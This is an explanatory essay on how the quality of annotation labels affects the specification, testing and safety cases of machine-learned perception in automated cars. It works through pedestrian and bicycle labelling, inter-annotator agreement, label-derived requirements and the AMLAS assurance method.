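# How labelling quality bears on specifying AI systems for safety-critical use

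## What a label is and how it can be wrong

Engineers now build most image-recognition software from examples instead of writing it rule by rule. They collect the examples, have people attach the right answer to each one, and run a program that adjusts a model until its outputs match those answers. This method is called supervised learning, and each answer is called a label, or annotation. A label can be a class name such as "pedestrian", a box around an object, or a diagnosis. Supervised learning underlies the perception systems of automated cars and many devices that read medical scans.

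In a safety-critical use, a wrong output can injure or kill someone, and preventing that depends heavily on these labels. Engineers test conventional software against a written specification. A learned component may have one too, but the model learns from the labels, and testers compare its outputs with labels. Where the labels differ from what the designers meant, the model tends to follow the labels, and a test that relies on the same labels will usually miss the difference.

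### From intended function to test result

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is approaching a person who is pushing a bicycle across the road. The intended function is that the car must not hit them. Engineers turn this into a more detailed specification of which road users count, from what distance the camera component must report them and how often it may miss one. They also specify the conditions in which these requirements must hold. For a driving system, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light conditions in which it should operate. A person pushing a bicycle on an unlit road at night is inside the ODD of a car built for night driving but outside that of a daytime shuttle.

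Someone then turns the specification into an annotation guideline, the instructions annotators work from. *Annotation Instructions*, a help page from the Swedish annotation supplier Kognic, defines such an instruction as a specification of what the customer wants annotated, with guidance on how to annotate it. One of its examples is a 3D box that encloses a car but not its side mirrors. Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016) describe Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They used a single table of class definitions both to guide the labelling and to control its quality. The annotators apply the guideline to the images, and engineers train a model on one share of the labelled images and test it on another. Labels used as the correct answers in this way are called ground truth, whether or not they are right.

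In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York turn this chain into a method of safety assurance. They start from the safety requirements on the whole system, translate them into requirements on the model, and from these derive requirements on the data, including the accuracy of the labels. They then check the trained model against verification data kept apart from its development. The result is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Each translation needs its own justification, because a good test result supports a claim about the person with the bicycle only if the requirements at every step covered that person.

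### Pedestrian, cyclist or two objects

Public driving datasets differ on how to label a person pushing a bicycle. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) uses the rules of the self-driving company Waymo, under which someone riding a bicycle is a cyclist and someone pushing one is a pedestrian, whose label excludes the bicycle. Under the fuller list of Waymo's rules in *CorrMem* (2026), a pedestrian's label includes an umbrella or a small handbag but not an object longer than two metres, and a child in a stroller gets a separate box that excludes the stroller.

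Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* also has separate classes for person and rider. The test is to imagine the human moving one metre and stopping again. If they would walk that metre, they count as a person. *InfraParis* (2023), a later driving dataset, likewise counts people pushing bicycles as persons. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a set of laser scans, instead labels a bicycle with someone standing next to it as a "bicyclist". Laser points thin out with distance, which makes it hard to separate the human from the machine. *D²-City* (2019), a set of dashcam videos, has separate boxes for the person and the bicycle, and a shared group number links them when the person is riding. *ELSA* (2024), a dataset for studying social activity in streets, has one box for the person and the thing they are pushing.

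The label has no correct value until somebody states what it is for, so it would be odd to call any of these wrong. Someone who studies street life, for example, wants the pushed object in the box because it is part of the activity.

For braking, the answer depends on how the rest of the software uses the label. If the car brakes for any solid object in its path, the class makes no difference, but the outline does, because a bicycle is nearly two metres long and its front wheel may enter the lane before the person does. The class matters if the software uses each road user's typical class speed to predict where they will be in two seconds. In *nuScenes* (2020), another driving dataset, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles average 4. The software would therefore predict that someone stepping off the kerb with a bicycle will travel 2.6 metres if they are labelled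 "pedestrian" and 8 metres if they are labelled "cyclist". With a lane 3.5 metres wide, the first prediction puts them in front of the car and the second puts them well clear of it, so the class can decide whether the car brakes. Real prediction software would normally use the measured speed as well, which reduces the effect.

### Two uses of the same labels

Engineers use labels both to train a model and to test it. A wrong label in the training data does harm only to the extent that the model learns the error. A sound test can still expose that error, but there is no similar check for wrong labels in the test data.

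Suppose a test set contains 100 people pushing bicycles, and the annotators overlook ten of them, all in deep shadow. The model was trained on images in which the same annotators also overlooked people in deep shadow, and it misses the same ten. Its score is 90 out of 90, although it found only 90 of the 100 people. The test would count ten false alarms against a better model that finds all 100, so the engineers might well prefer the worse one.

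Paterson and colleagues insist that verification data be collected and managed independently of the model's development. This keeps developers from fitting the model to the data used to verify it. It gives less protection than it seems to, because the development and verification images can still be labelled under the same guideline or by the same annotators, and so contain the same kinds of labelling error.

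Two boxes around the same object almost never coincide exactly. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Suppose the annotator draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high around the person alone, and the model returns a single 100 by 100 box around the person and bicycle. The shared area is 4,000 pixels and the combined area is 10,000, so the IoU is 0.4. If the test requires an IoU of at least 0.5 to count a detection, the model fails on this image, even though it found everything the car has to avoid. IoU measures only how closely two boxes match, so it cannot be used to tell which one is better.

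### Four ways in which label and intent come apart

An annotation error is a label that breaks the guideline. Under Waymo's rules, an annotator makes one by including a pushed bicycle in the pedestrian's outline, or by labelling the person "cyclist" because of the wheels. Well-known datasets contain many such errors. Vats and colleagues found that Waymo's published labels often break Waymo's own rules, sometimes following a rule in one frame and breaking it moments later in the same scene. They had to assemble 101 samples that followed the rules by hand before they could score anything fairly. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, shows an example from EuroCity Persons, a large collection of street images, in which a scooter rider is labelled "pedestrian" and the scooter has no label. According to *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), rider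 and vehicle should each have had a box. The annotation team can correct errors like these on its own, by having a reviewer compare the label with the guideline and change it.

In a guideline mismatch, the label follows the guideline, but the guideline departs from the specification. For example, the specification for the braking function might require the camera component to report a person together with whatever they are pushing, but the engineers adopt Waymo's rules to save time. Annotators who follow those rules would leave out a bicycle that a person is pushing, and a reviewer using the same rules would find nothing to correct. Only the owner of the guideline, typically the perception team at the car maker or its supplier, can correct it, and that team must then also pay for relabelling.

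A specification insufficiency is a case that the specification omits or treats wrongly, so a label that follows the specification can still be unsafe. For example, a specification might cover pedestrians at crossings and cyclists riding along the lane but omit people who walk a bicycle across the road between junctions. A woman was doing this in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 when an automated test car struck and killed her. Annotators can follow every document and label such a person "pedestrian" while the car has no suitable response to a pedestrian in that place. Relabelling cannot fix this, so the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system have to change the specification and then the guideline.

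The last possibility is an ambiguous case, an item on which competent annotators disagree because the data do not settle the answer. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) examines the border between pedestrian and rider. Someone pushing a bicycle is walking and therefore a pedestrian. Someone sitting on a bicycle at a red light is harder to classify, and a widely used rule makes them a pedestrian if they have at least one foot on the ground. But in some images the foot is hidden, and in others nobody can tell whether the person is on the bicycle or beside it. A rule could be added for hidden feet, but Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite set of rules will cover every case, and that a guideline too long to remember itself causes errors. They distinguish ambiguity from "label noise", which usually implies that the data contain a true label and that some annotators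 failed to give it.

Resolving an ambiguous label requires evidence that the picture does not contain. A few more frames of video, for example, may show whether the person is riding. If no such evidence settles the question, dataset makers have to decide how to treat the item, and their rules differ. Waymo's annotators leave an object unlabelled if the camera image does not show whether it is a pedestrian, so a model is not penalised in the test for missing such a person. EuroCity Persons annotators put a box around the doubtful figure and mark it as a region to ignore.

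Schwirten and colleagues took a third approach and removed the most ambiguous items from the training data of a pedestrian detector. They did not have several annotators' answers for each image, so they used a model to estimate how much annotators would disagree about whether the object was a human being. Precision (the share of detections that are real) rose, and recall (the share of real people found) fell slightly. However, the removed items were disproportionately people partly hidden behind something else, and the detector trained on all the data did better on heavily hidden people, including those who step out from between parked cars. For a braking function, the decision to discard ambiguous items should therefore lie with whoever is responsible for the specification, not with the annotation team. That person can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by having the specification accept either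 label, for example if the car has to brake in the same way for a figure on a bicycle and a figure beside one.

### Random errors, systematic errors and agreement

A labelling error is random when it is unrelated to what the image shows, as when a tired annotator labels one pushed bicycle in fifty "cyclist", whatever the light, distance or street. In training, the forty-nine correct labels outweigh the bad one. An error is systematic when it recurs in the same way on the same kind of item, for instance when annotators label every pushed bicycle photographed at night "cyclist". A model learns that pattern as readily as any other regularity in its data. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of 18 annotation errors based on interviews, and reports systematic mislabelling among the errors that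 practitioners consider most damaging.

Guideline mismatches and specification insufficiencies are systematic from the outset because everyone downstream works from the same text. Annotation errors can be random, as when an annotator slips, or systematic, as when an annotator misreads a rule and keeps misapplying it. Ambiguous cases produce inconsistent answers until someone imposes a tie-break rule, which makes the answers uniform whether or not they suit the braking function.

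The standard way to look for scatter is to give the same items to two annotators and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pedestrians for "intends to cross". Both say "yes" for 5 and "no" for 85. They disagree on the other 10, and each says "yes" to five of those. Agreement is 90%. But each annotator said "yes" 10 times and "no" 90 times, and two people answering at random at those rates would both say "yes" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "no" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

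Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement to expect by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two annotators were closer to chance than to perfect agreement. The raw counts also show low agreement on the pedestrians who matter most to a braking function. Of the 15 people who at least one annotator thought meant to cross, the two agreed on only 5.

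People who use kappa regularly still confuse it with percentage agreement. Saeeda and colleagues report a kappa of 0.8 between the two researchers who coded their interviews and equate it with 80% agreement. The two figures are the same only if chance agreement is zero. With chance agreement at 82%, as in the example above, annotators would have to agree on about 96% of the items to reach a kappa of 0.8. The error does not harm their taxonomy, but in a label requirement it would set the wrong threshold.

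Kappa also compares annotators only with each other. It measures the disagreement caused by careless slips and ambiguous images, but does not detect an error that both annotators share. Two people who follow a guideline that leaves out the bicycle can reach a kappa of 1 on their class labels even though every box they draw is missing the front wheel.

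## Whether labelled examples can serve as a specification

One more sentence in the guideline would put the pushed bicycle back in the box, but Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite set of rules can cover every image. If they are right, the labels have to specify whatever the guideline leaves out, and researchers disagree about whether labels can do this.

### The grounding problem

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) starts from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The standard assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely and check each design step against them. That assumption holds for a requirement to detect obstacles within 10 metres, because radar and laser scanners can measure whether something solid is there, but not for a requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10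 metres, because nobody can list the conditions that make something a pedestrian.

Salay and Czarnecki try defining a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. Anything that meets this description is very probably a pedestrian, but many pedestrians don't meet it, such as someone in a wheelchair or someone whose head is hidden behind a van. The description is also easy to write in formal logic, with terms such as Leg(*x*) and Torso(*x*), but hard to apply to an image. A program has to identify which pixels are a leg, and "leg" is as hard to define as "pedestrian". The grounding problem is that the definition replaces one term that nobody can tie to pixels with four others.

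*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and others, makes the same point using the dictionary definition of "pedestrian". "A person going on foot" excludes wheelchair users. "Person" includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", and each further definition uses terms that also need explaining. The white paper concedes that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It does more harm in machine learning because a word like "human" is so far removed from a grid of pixel values.

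Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how a missing specification affects verification and testing. They judged which of the methods in ISO 26262 would still apply, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods no longer apply, even if engineers can understand how the model works internally. If there is a specification but engineers can't interpret the model, as is usual with neural networks, three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, but 97% of the testing methods still do. The scores depend on the two researchers' own reading of each method, so the exact figures matter little. The pattern is plausible, though, because testers need to know the correct output to judge whether a model has passed.

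### What could still count as a specification

They propose writing down as much of the specification as possible and setting requirements on the dataset for the rest. A partial specification is a constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy, even if it does not determine the output. One example is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. Another kind is an invariant, which requires that a certain change to the image should not affect the output. If *F* is the classifier, *I* an image and *g* a change such as adding snow or shifting everything one pixel to the right, then *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*). Engineers can use such constraints to check labels, generate new training images, or monitor the component on the road.

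For anything to count as a specification, Salay and Czarnecki set four conditions:

- It covers a large, possibly infinite, set of cases.
- Its meaning, in the sense of which cases belong to the set, has a formal definition.
- A human who examines it can grasp where the set ends.
- A program can query it and draw inferences from it.

None of these has to be written in words. Salay and Czarnecki would accept a deformable part model, which is roughly a jointed figure that a program fits to the pixels, although engineers still have to train part of it on examples.

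A set of labelled images fails the first condition because its labels give the correct answer only for the images it contains, even if there are a hundred thousand of them. Dangerous cases are often so rare that the set includes few or none. Training the model on the set does not verify anything, because training fits the model to those same examples. The third condition is just as hard to meet, because nobody can look through that many images and learn exactly what counts as a "pedestrian".

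An annotation guideline does better on both counts, because it applies to images that nobody has taken yet and people can read it. But it is informal, and it works only because annotators already know what a leg looks like. They use that knowledge to connect the guideline's words to what an image shows, and the labels are the only record of how they did so. This is the best reason to give labels some role in the specification, despite their faults.

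### Labels as part of the specification

Paterson and colleagues appear to treat labelled examples as a specification when they describe data as an encoding of the component's specification. In their method, however, the written safety requirements come first and remain authoritative. They admit that a limit on labelling error is hard to set where labelling takes judgement, and suggest staff training to help, which is much weaker than a limit. They also point out that training a model repeatedly produces distinct models, several of which may satisfy all the requirements. Two such models can still disagree about a figure in an image that nobody labelled. Ordinary specifications also leave some choices to the implementer, but the engineers usually know which ones.

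Delseny and colleagues hold that the dataset must count as part of the specification, and that for some functions data may be the only way to state the intent. Labels must therefore meet the same standards as any other requirement, including correctness, completeness and consistency. This is a severe demand, because certification engineers review requirements one at a time, and a mislabelled image becomes a wrong requirement that somebody has approved.

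The white paper lists "specifiability", the ability to capture a system's needs and constraints, among the main unsolved challenges for certifying machine learning. Two of its open questions are how to find behaviours that training adds but nobody asked for, and how to decide when the specification needs no further revision.

### Labels as a fallible test oracle

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines a test's expected output. For conventional software, someone who had no part in writing the program can supply the oracle. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, observe that supervised learning removes this separation, because the labelled data must come first and then shape the software. They conclude that engineers should test the oracle too.

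Liem and Panichella treated four well-known neural networks as four experts and ran them on the 50,000 validation images from the 2012 recognition challenge of ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Each image has one official label out of 1,000. For 2,269 images, or 4.5%, none of the four networks had the official label among its five most likely answers, although each network includes the official label in its top five for more than 90% of the images overall.

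They then measured each network's uncertainty using Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the network gives to class *i*. Entropy is 0 bits when a network gives all its probability to one class, and 2 bits when it divides the probability evenly among four. High entropy in all four networks suggests that the image shows no clear object. In one such image, the standard cropping step had removed the labelled kneepad and left a white patch. Low entropy in all four networks, combined with agreement on a class other than the label, suggests that the label is wrong, or at least doesn't name the most obvious object. For example, all four networks classified an image as "baseball" with full confidence, though its official label is "bucket".

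Other failures came from the list of classes. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, and the four networks predicted one in place of the other in a total of 114 cases. All four networks misclassified 18 of the 50 images in the "velvet" class, which is a material rather than an object. Liem and Panichella also searched a dictionary database for class names with overlapping meanings and found 19 pairs. Some of these are false positives: "cock" and "hammer" are synonyms as parts of a gun, but the ImageNet classes are a bird and a tool.

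The 4.5% is therefore the share of labels flagged as suspect, not an error rate, and Liem and Panichella do not report how many of the 2,269 flagged labels are wrong. The method is also weak at finding systematic errors, because all four networks learned from ImageNet's own training labels. It can find an image labelled "bucket" that should have been labelled "baseball", but it would probably miss a labelling rule that leaves every pushed bicycle out of the bounding box. A person still has to judge which discrepancies could hurt anyone.

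### Human performance as the yardstick

One way around the missing definition is to specify the component by comparison with people. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the component's either. To turn this into a testable requirement, they needed to know how much change people tolerate.

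Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 participants photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between "car" and "not car". Some photographs were unaltered, and others had one of eight changes, such as frost, blur or altered brightness. The researchers scored the visible damage from 0 (none that people would notice) to 1, and found the point at which people's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost on ImageNet photographs, there was no such drop up to a damage score of 0.84.

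Hu and colleagues derive two requirements from such thresholds. Correctness-preservation requires the component to be at least as accurate on changed images within the human range as on the originals, which engineers need labels to check. Prediction-preservation requires the component to keep giving the same answer as before the change, which engineers can check without labels for the test images. This makes the second requirement attractive where labels are scarce or suspect. Hu and colleagues report that their checks on 13 existing image classifiers exposed reliability gaps that other methods missed.

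Both requirements are relative, however. Hu and colleagues illustrate the first with a network that classifies one image in three correctly both before and after a change in brightness, and so meets the requirement. A detector that misses every person pushing a bicycle, in both sun and frost, would fully satisfy prediction-preservation. A safety requirement also needs a minimum level of performance on the unchanged images, and testers cannot measure that without labels.

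Hu and colleagues also state that engineers cannot carry a threshold over from one kind of image to another. On a second dataset with much smaller images, the figure for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. In driving, a standard that requires a car to detect only what people can see would also excuse failures on unlit roads, where human eyesight is poor and an infrared camera could do better.

### Whether there is a true label at all

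Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, more radically assumes that the true target, the answer a model is supposed to learn, does not objectively exist as something universally accessible. He allows developers to make this assumption even where a target physically exists, because someone starting work on a task may have no idea what the target is. He proposes replacing the single ground truth with several "inaccurate true targets" for each item, contributed by both experts and non-experts. Each captures some of the facts, and developers assess a model by its logical consistency with the whole set.

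This approach suits some labels better than others. Whether a man standing astride a stationary bicycle is a pedestrian or a rider is partly a matter of convention, so keeping both answers may well be more honest than choosing one. But whether there is a man in front of the car is a matter of fact. Yang's definition also relies on the underlying target it gives up, since each partial target must contain only facts that belong to the underlying target, and nobody can confirm that without access to it. He answers that the underlying target is only a conceptual reference and that his procedures never use it. Those procedures can therefore check only whether the partial targets are consistent and together cover enough, and a set of labels that all omit the same person could pass.

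Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, treat perception as measurement, which lets them keep the idea of a true answer without requiring certainty about it. An engineer who measures a steel rod reports a value and a range within which the true length could reasonably lie, after working through each source of error. Perceptual uncertainty is likewise the limited knowledge a car has about the true state of its surroundings, for instance whether a pedestrian is standing still. A safety requirement sets a bound on that uncertainty for each driving situation.

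They name seven sources of it:

1. The concept may be open to interpretation.
2. The situations used in development may not cover the ones that matter.
3. The scene may hide what the car needs to know.
4. The sensors may not capture it.
5. The labels may be uncertain.
6. The model may have learned something other than what the developers intended.
7. The road may differ from the training data.

Labelling uncertainty partly results from other items on the list. Annotators disagree because the concept is vague, because the scene or the sensor left too little information in the image, or because someone made a mistake. Even Czarnecki and Salay's own definition of a pedestrian, as a person within a road who is neither a rider nor a vehicle occupant, is vague. Annotators might disagree about whether a woman waiting on the pavement counts, depending on what they take "road" to include.

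For this reason they propose disagreement between annotators as a measure of how unclear a concept is. A simple count of disagreements mixes all the causes together, so they would also have annotators give feedback and record features such as distance and lighting. Disagreement about figures that are close and well lit would then suggest a problem with the definition, while disagreement about distant figures at dusk would suggest a problem with the camera. The framework comes from a position paper, which contains no measurements and leaves open how much each cause contributes to the total disagreement.

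### What labels leave out and what text leaves out

Even a flawless label omits information that a braking function depends on. A box drawn exactly around a woman and the bicycle she is pushing does not record how far a detection can deviate from it before the car misjudges its distance from them. That tolerance comes from a threshold, such as a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which somebody chooses separately and often applies to every object.

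Labels also do not record how bad each mistake would be. Liem and Panichella point out that under the usual encoding a miniature poodle is as far from a standard poodle as from a beer bottle. A model would likewise be penalised equally for mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian and for mistaking her for a lamp post. Engineers can give some errors more weight in training or scoring, but the weights have to come from an analysis of hazards.

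A missing label is even harder to interpret. It can mean that nobody was there, that the annotator could not tell, or that the guideline excludes people that far away. Some datasets remove part of this doubt by marking regions to ignore, but this adds a new kind of label, and engineers have to look up what it permits in the text. Labels also cover only the cases that someone recorded, whereas the sentence "snow makes no difference" also applies to snowfall that nobody has recorded.

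Fifty labelled examples can show what a leg looks like under a long coat at dusk, which no sentence can convey. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that people understand categories like "pedestrian" through examples as well as rules. That would explain why guideline writers so often work out what they meant only when an annotator sends them an image that is hard to label.

### When text and labels conflict

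Salay and Czarnecki would use the partial specification to check the data, and Paterson and colleagues validate data against written requirements. Both procedures give the text priority over the labels. That is right for the pushed bicycle, which the specification includes and the labels omit. But if the text defines a pedestrian as a person on foot and the annotators, using common sense, have labelled wheelchair users as pedestrians, "correcting" those labels would make the car more dangerous. Delseny and colleagues remark that such a definition may be invalid rather than ambiguous. The height limit of 8 feet has the same flaw, because it would exclude a street performer on stilts.

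The case for letting the text prevail over the labels rests on responsibility rather than accuracy, since both are attempts to state the intended function and either can be wrong. Engineers can trace a written requirement back to a hazard, and a named person answers for it, while a label comes from an annotator who may have spent a few seconds on the image. If labels could override the text unnoticed, the requirement would change without anyone deciding to change it. It is safer to keep the text in force until its owner amends it, and to require the owner to review any recurring conflict. If the dataset counts as part of the specification, as Delseny and colleagues hold, the conflict is a contradiction inside one document, and the owner has to resolve it before any test result means much. In practice, the owner has to review the conflict under either approach.

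The written specification and the labelled examples differ most in cases the text does not cover. In those cases the labels are the only statement of intent and take precedence by default, so the owner of the specification has good reason to inspect a sample of them in person.

### Recorded driving as the label

Some developers avoid object labels by training one network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. The examples are recordings of people driving, and the label is whatever the driver did. Salay and Czarnecki leave this "end-to-end" approach outside their analysis, which assumes separate components with well-defined functions. The approach does remove one difficulty, because a driver who slows for a woman pushing a bicycle provides a usable example without deciding what to call her or where her outline ends.

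The labels still have gaps, because the recording contains one acceptable action and doesn't show how far the acceptable range extends. Suppose the driver was travelling at 50 km/h and began to brake 40 metres before the woman. Braking at 75 metres would have been overcautious, and braking at 5 metres would have killed or injured her. Both differ from the recorded braking point by 35 metres, so they count as equally wrong under a score that measures only that difference.

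Recorded driving can also contain unacceptable actions. If a driver looking at his phone passes the woman at half a metre without braking, his action becomes the label "carry on". A reviewer who compares the label with the recording will find no error, because the driver did carry on. To remove such episodes, developers need a criterion for good driving, and "leave enough room" is hard to specify for the same reason as "pedestrian". Recorded driving is in effect a specification by human performance, but each example comes from one driver acting once, whereas Hu and colleagues had five people judge every image. The recordings also hold few examples of the situations from which a car most needs to recover, because careful drivers seldom get into them.

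Engineers also lose a way to check whether the system detected the woman. They can compare a separate camera component's output with a label, but a network that outputs only steering and braking has no detection output to compare. If the car slowed down, it may have done so because of her or because of the bend behind her.

Developers can still test the system by checking whether the car ever hits anyone or passes too close. To do this, they need a written requirement and must know where the people were. They know this in a simulator because they placed the people themselves, but in footage from real roads, somebody has to mark the people by hand.

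## Deriving label requirements in worked safety cases

How accurately people have to mark pedestrians in road footage depends on what the car must do about them. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works this out for a self-driving car approaching a crossing. It starts with the requirement that the car as a whole must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and leaves aside the requirement that the car must not stop unnecessarily.

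### From the crossing to the box

The operational design domain (ODD) is British roads in daylight and variable weather. Gauerhof and colleagues also assume that people cross only at the crossing, so none of the requirements they derive covers someone walking a bicycle across the road between junctions.

A stereo camera near the rear-view mirror supplies 30 images a second, and a neural network draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. This detector has to meet three performance requirements:

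- RQ1: when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position. "Close" means within one metre.
- RQ1.1: it misses no pedestrian in more than one of five frames.
- RQ1.2: it places each pedestrian within 50 cm of their actual position.

The 50 metres comes from the braking distance. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h every second, and conclude that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, though, the car would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, covering only 25 metres. A stopping distance of 50 metres would fit braking half as hard. The longer distance errs on the side of safety for the car, but it makes people harder to outline when labelling, because they look half as tall from twice as far away.

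The one-in-five rule allows for limited computing power, which may stop the detector from finding everyone in every frame. The next component in the car ignores a change that lasts a single frame. Gauerhof and colleagues state that the 50 cm figure leaves a sufficient safety margin, but they give no calculation.

They then derive requirements on the data, three of which concern the labels:

- RQ14: each box includes the whole pedestrian.
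- RQ15: no box is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would include the whole pedestrian.
- RQ16: every pedestrian in the data has a correct label.

RQ14 follows from the 50 cm limit, because testers measure the detector's error against the label. If the label cuts off an outstretched arm, the detector's output can be within 50 cm of the label but more than 50 cm from the person's hand. RQ15 prevents annotators from satisfying RQ14 with oversized boxes, which would mark empty road as occupied. RQ16 follows from the one-in-five rule, because a model trained on images with unlabelled people may learn to miss people.

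This derivation is useful because an engineer can trace each label requirement back to a car that fails to stop. It also has gaps. RQ1.2 allows the detector the whole 50 cm of error and leaves none for the labels. If a label is 20 cm out, a detected position 50 cm from the label can be 70 cm from the person. The engineers would have to split the allowance, for instance into 10 cm for the labels and 40 cm for the detector.

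The one-in-five rule also requires testers to know which boxes in successive frames show the same person. If an annotator swaps the identities of two people halfway across, each box can satisfy RQ14 and RQ15 even though the count of missed frames for each person is wrong. RQ16 would cover this only if "correct" includes the person's identity from frame to frame.

The most serious gap is in the phrase "the whole pedestrian". In the earlier example, the box was 40 pixels wide around the person alone and 100 around the person and bicycle. If the bicycle does not count as part of the pedestrian, the wider box exceeds the smallest permissible one by 150%, and a reviewer applying RQ15 would have the annotator exclude the bicycle. A strict label requirement can therefore enforce a guideline mismatch. The specification must define what belongs inside the box before anyone applies the 10% limit.

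### What a 10% tolerance permits

Two illustrative calculations, neither of them from Gauerhof and colleagues, show how much depends on the use of the box.

Suppose the smallest box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the annotator draws one that is 44 by 110, exactly at the RQ15 limit. A perfect detector returns the smallest box. Its IoU with the label is

4,000 / 4,840 = 1 / 1.21 ≈ 0.83.

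If the test requires an IoU of 0.85, the perfect detector fails, but a detector passes if it has learned to draw loose boxes like the annotator's. Engineers therefore have to choose the label tolerance and the pass mark together. Lowering the pass mark to 0.5 removes this conflict, but a box that covers only half of a tightly labelled person would then pass.

For the second calculation, suppose the car judges distance by how tall a person appears in the image. Apparent height is inversely proportional to distance, so if the detector learns to draw boxes 10% too tall, a person at 50 metres will seem to be at

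50 / 1.1 ≈ 45.5 metres.

The error is 4.5 metres, nine times the permitted 50 cm. To stay within 50 cm, the box height would have to be accurate to about 1%. A box that is too tall at least makes the person seem nearer, so the car brakes early. If every label were too tall by exactly 10%, engineers could correct for it with a single factor, but RQ15 allows any error from 0 to 10%.

Gauerhof and colleagues chose a stereo camera, which avoids this problem because it can measure distance from the difference between its two views. The box then only has to show which part of the image belongs to the person, and a 10% tolerance may be adequate for that. At least 17% of the area in the 44 by 110 label is still background, so the software must not use the distance of the road behind the person as the person's distance. If the manufacturer later switched to a single camera and estimated distance from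 height, the same labels would no longer be good enough.

Engineers can also compensate for imprecise boxes by having the software enlarge every detected box by a fixed margin before the car decides whether to brake. The margin has to cover how far the detector's box falls short of the label plus how far the label falls short of the person. Tests against the labels measure only the first error, so the engineers still need RQ14 or a separate measurement of label error. A margin of a few pixels would make up for a clipped elbow but not for a missing bicycle, and it doesn't help when the detector misses a person altogether. Enlarging the boxes also makes more of the free road look occupied, which RQ15 was meant to prevent.

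### A public dataset against the requirements

Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD, a public set of dashcam videos of pedestrians filmed in North America and Eastern Europe, and then compared the dataset with their requirements. It met the requirements for image format and camera position but not those for British crossings, because it contains no "pelican" crossings, which have push-button signals. It also lacked fog, people running, people with disabilities and people carrying umbrellas. Most of the pedestrians were very close to the car, although RQ1 concerns people 50 metres away or more.

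They could reach no verdict on RQ14 to RQ16. They knew which software the annotators had used to draw the boxes, but found no information on how anyone had checked that the boxes were correct. Their paper shows that a safety engineer who wants to rely on JAAD's labels has no evidence that they are good. It does not show that the labels are bad, because the study did not measure the labels themselves.

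To produce such evidence, reviewers could redraw a random sample of boxes to check RQ14 and RQ15. This would not reveal missing boxes, so for RQ16 they would have to search whole images for unlabelled people. A sample also cannot prove that every label is correct. If reviewers checked 300 random labels and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To make RQ16 testable, engineers would have to replace "every pedestrian" with a maximum error rate, preferably lower for people near the crossing.

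The lack of evidence also makes the detector's results hard to interpret. Gauerhof and colleagues report a log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over a range of false-alarm rates. It was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Nobody can tell how much of this is due to the detector and how much to the labels, though 47% is high enough that label errors alone seem an unlikely explanation. The team could not test the one-in-five rule because they lacked the software to follow detections from frame to frame.

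### Stop signs and the York method

The method behind this work is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages: scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. The journal version by Paterson and colleagues applies them to a camera component that must recognise stop signs.

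They begin with how many stop signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles. From that figure and the number of signs along the way, engineers can work out how likely the car may be to miss a single sign. The car sees each sign in many frames, so they can then calculate in how many of them the component must detect it. Paterson and colleagues describe these steps without giving figures for them, and arrive at three requirements:

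- SR1: the component detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: in each frame, the probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1%.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

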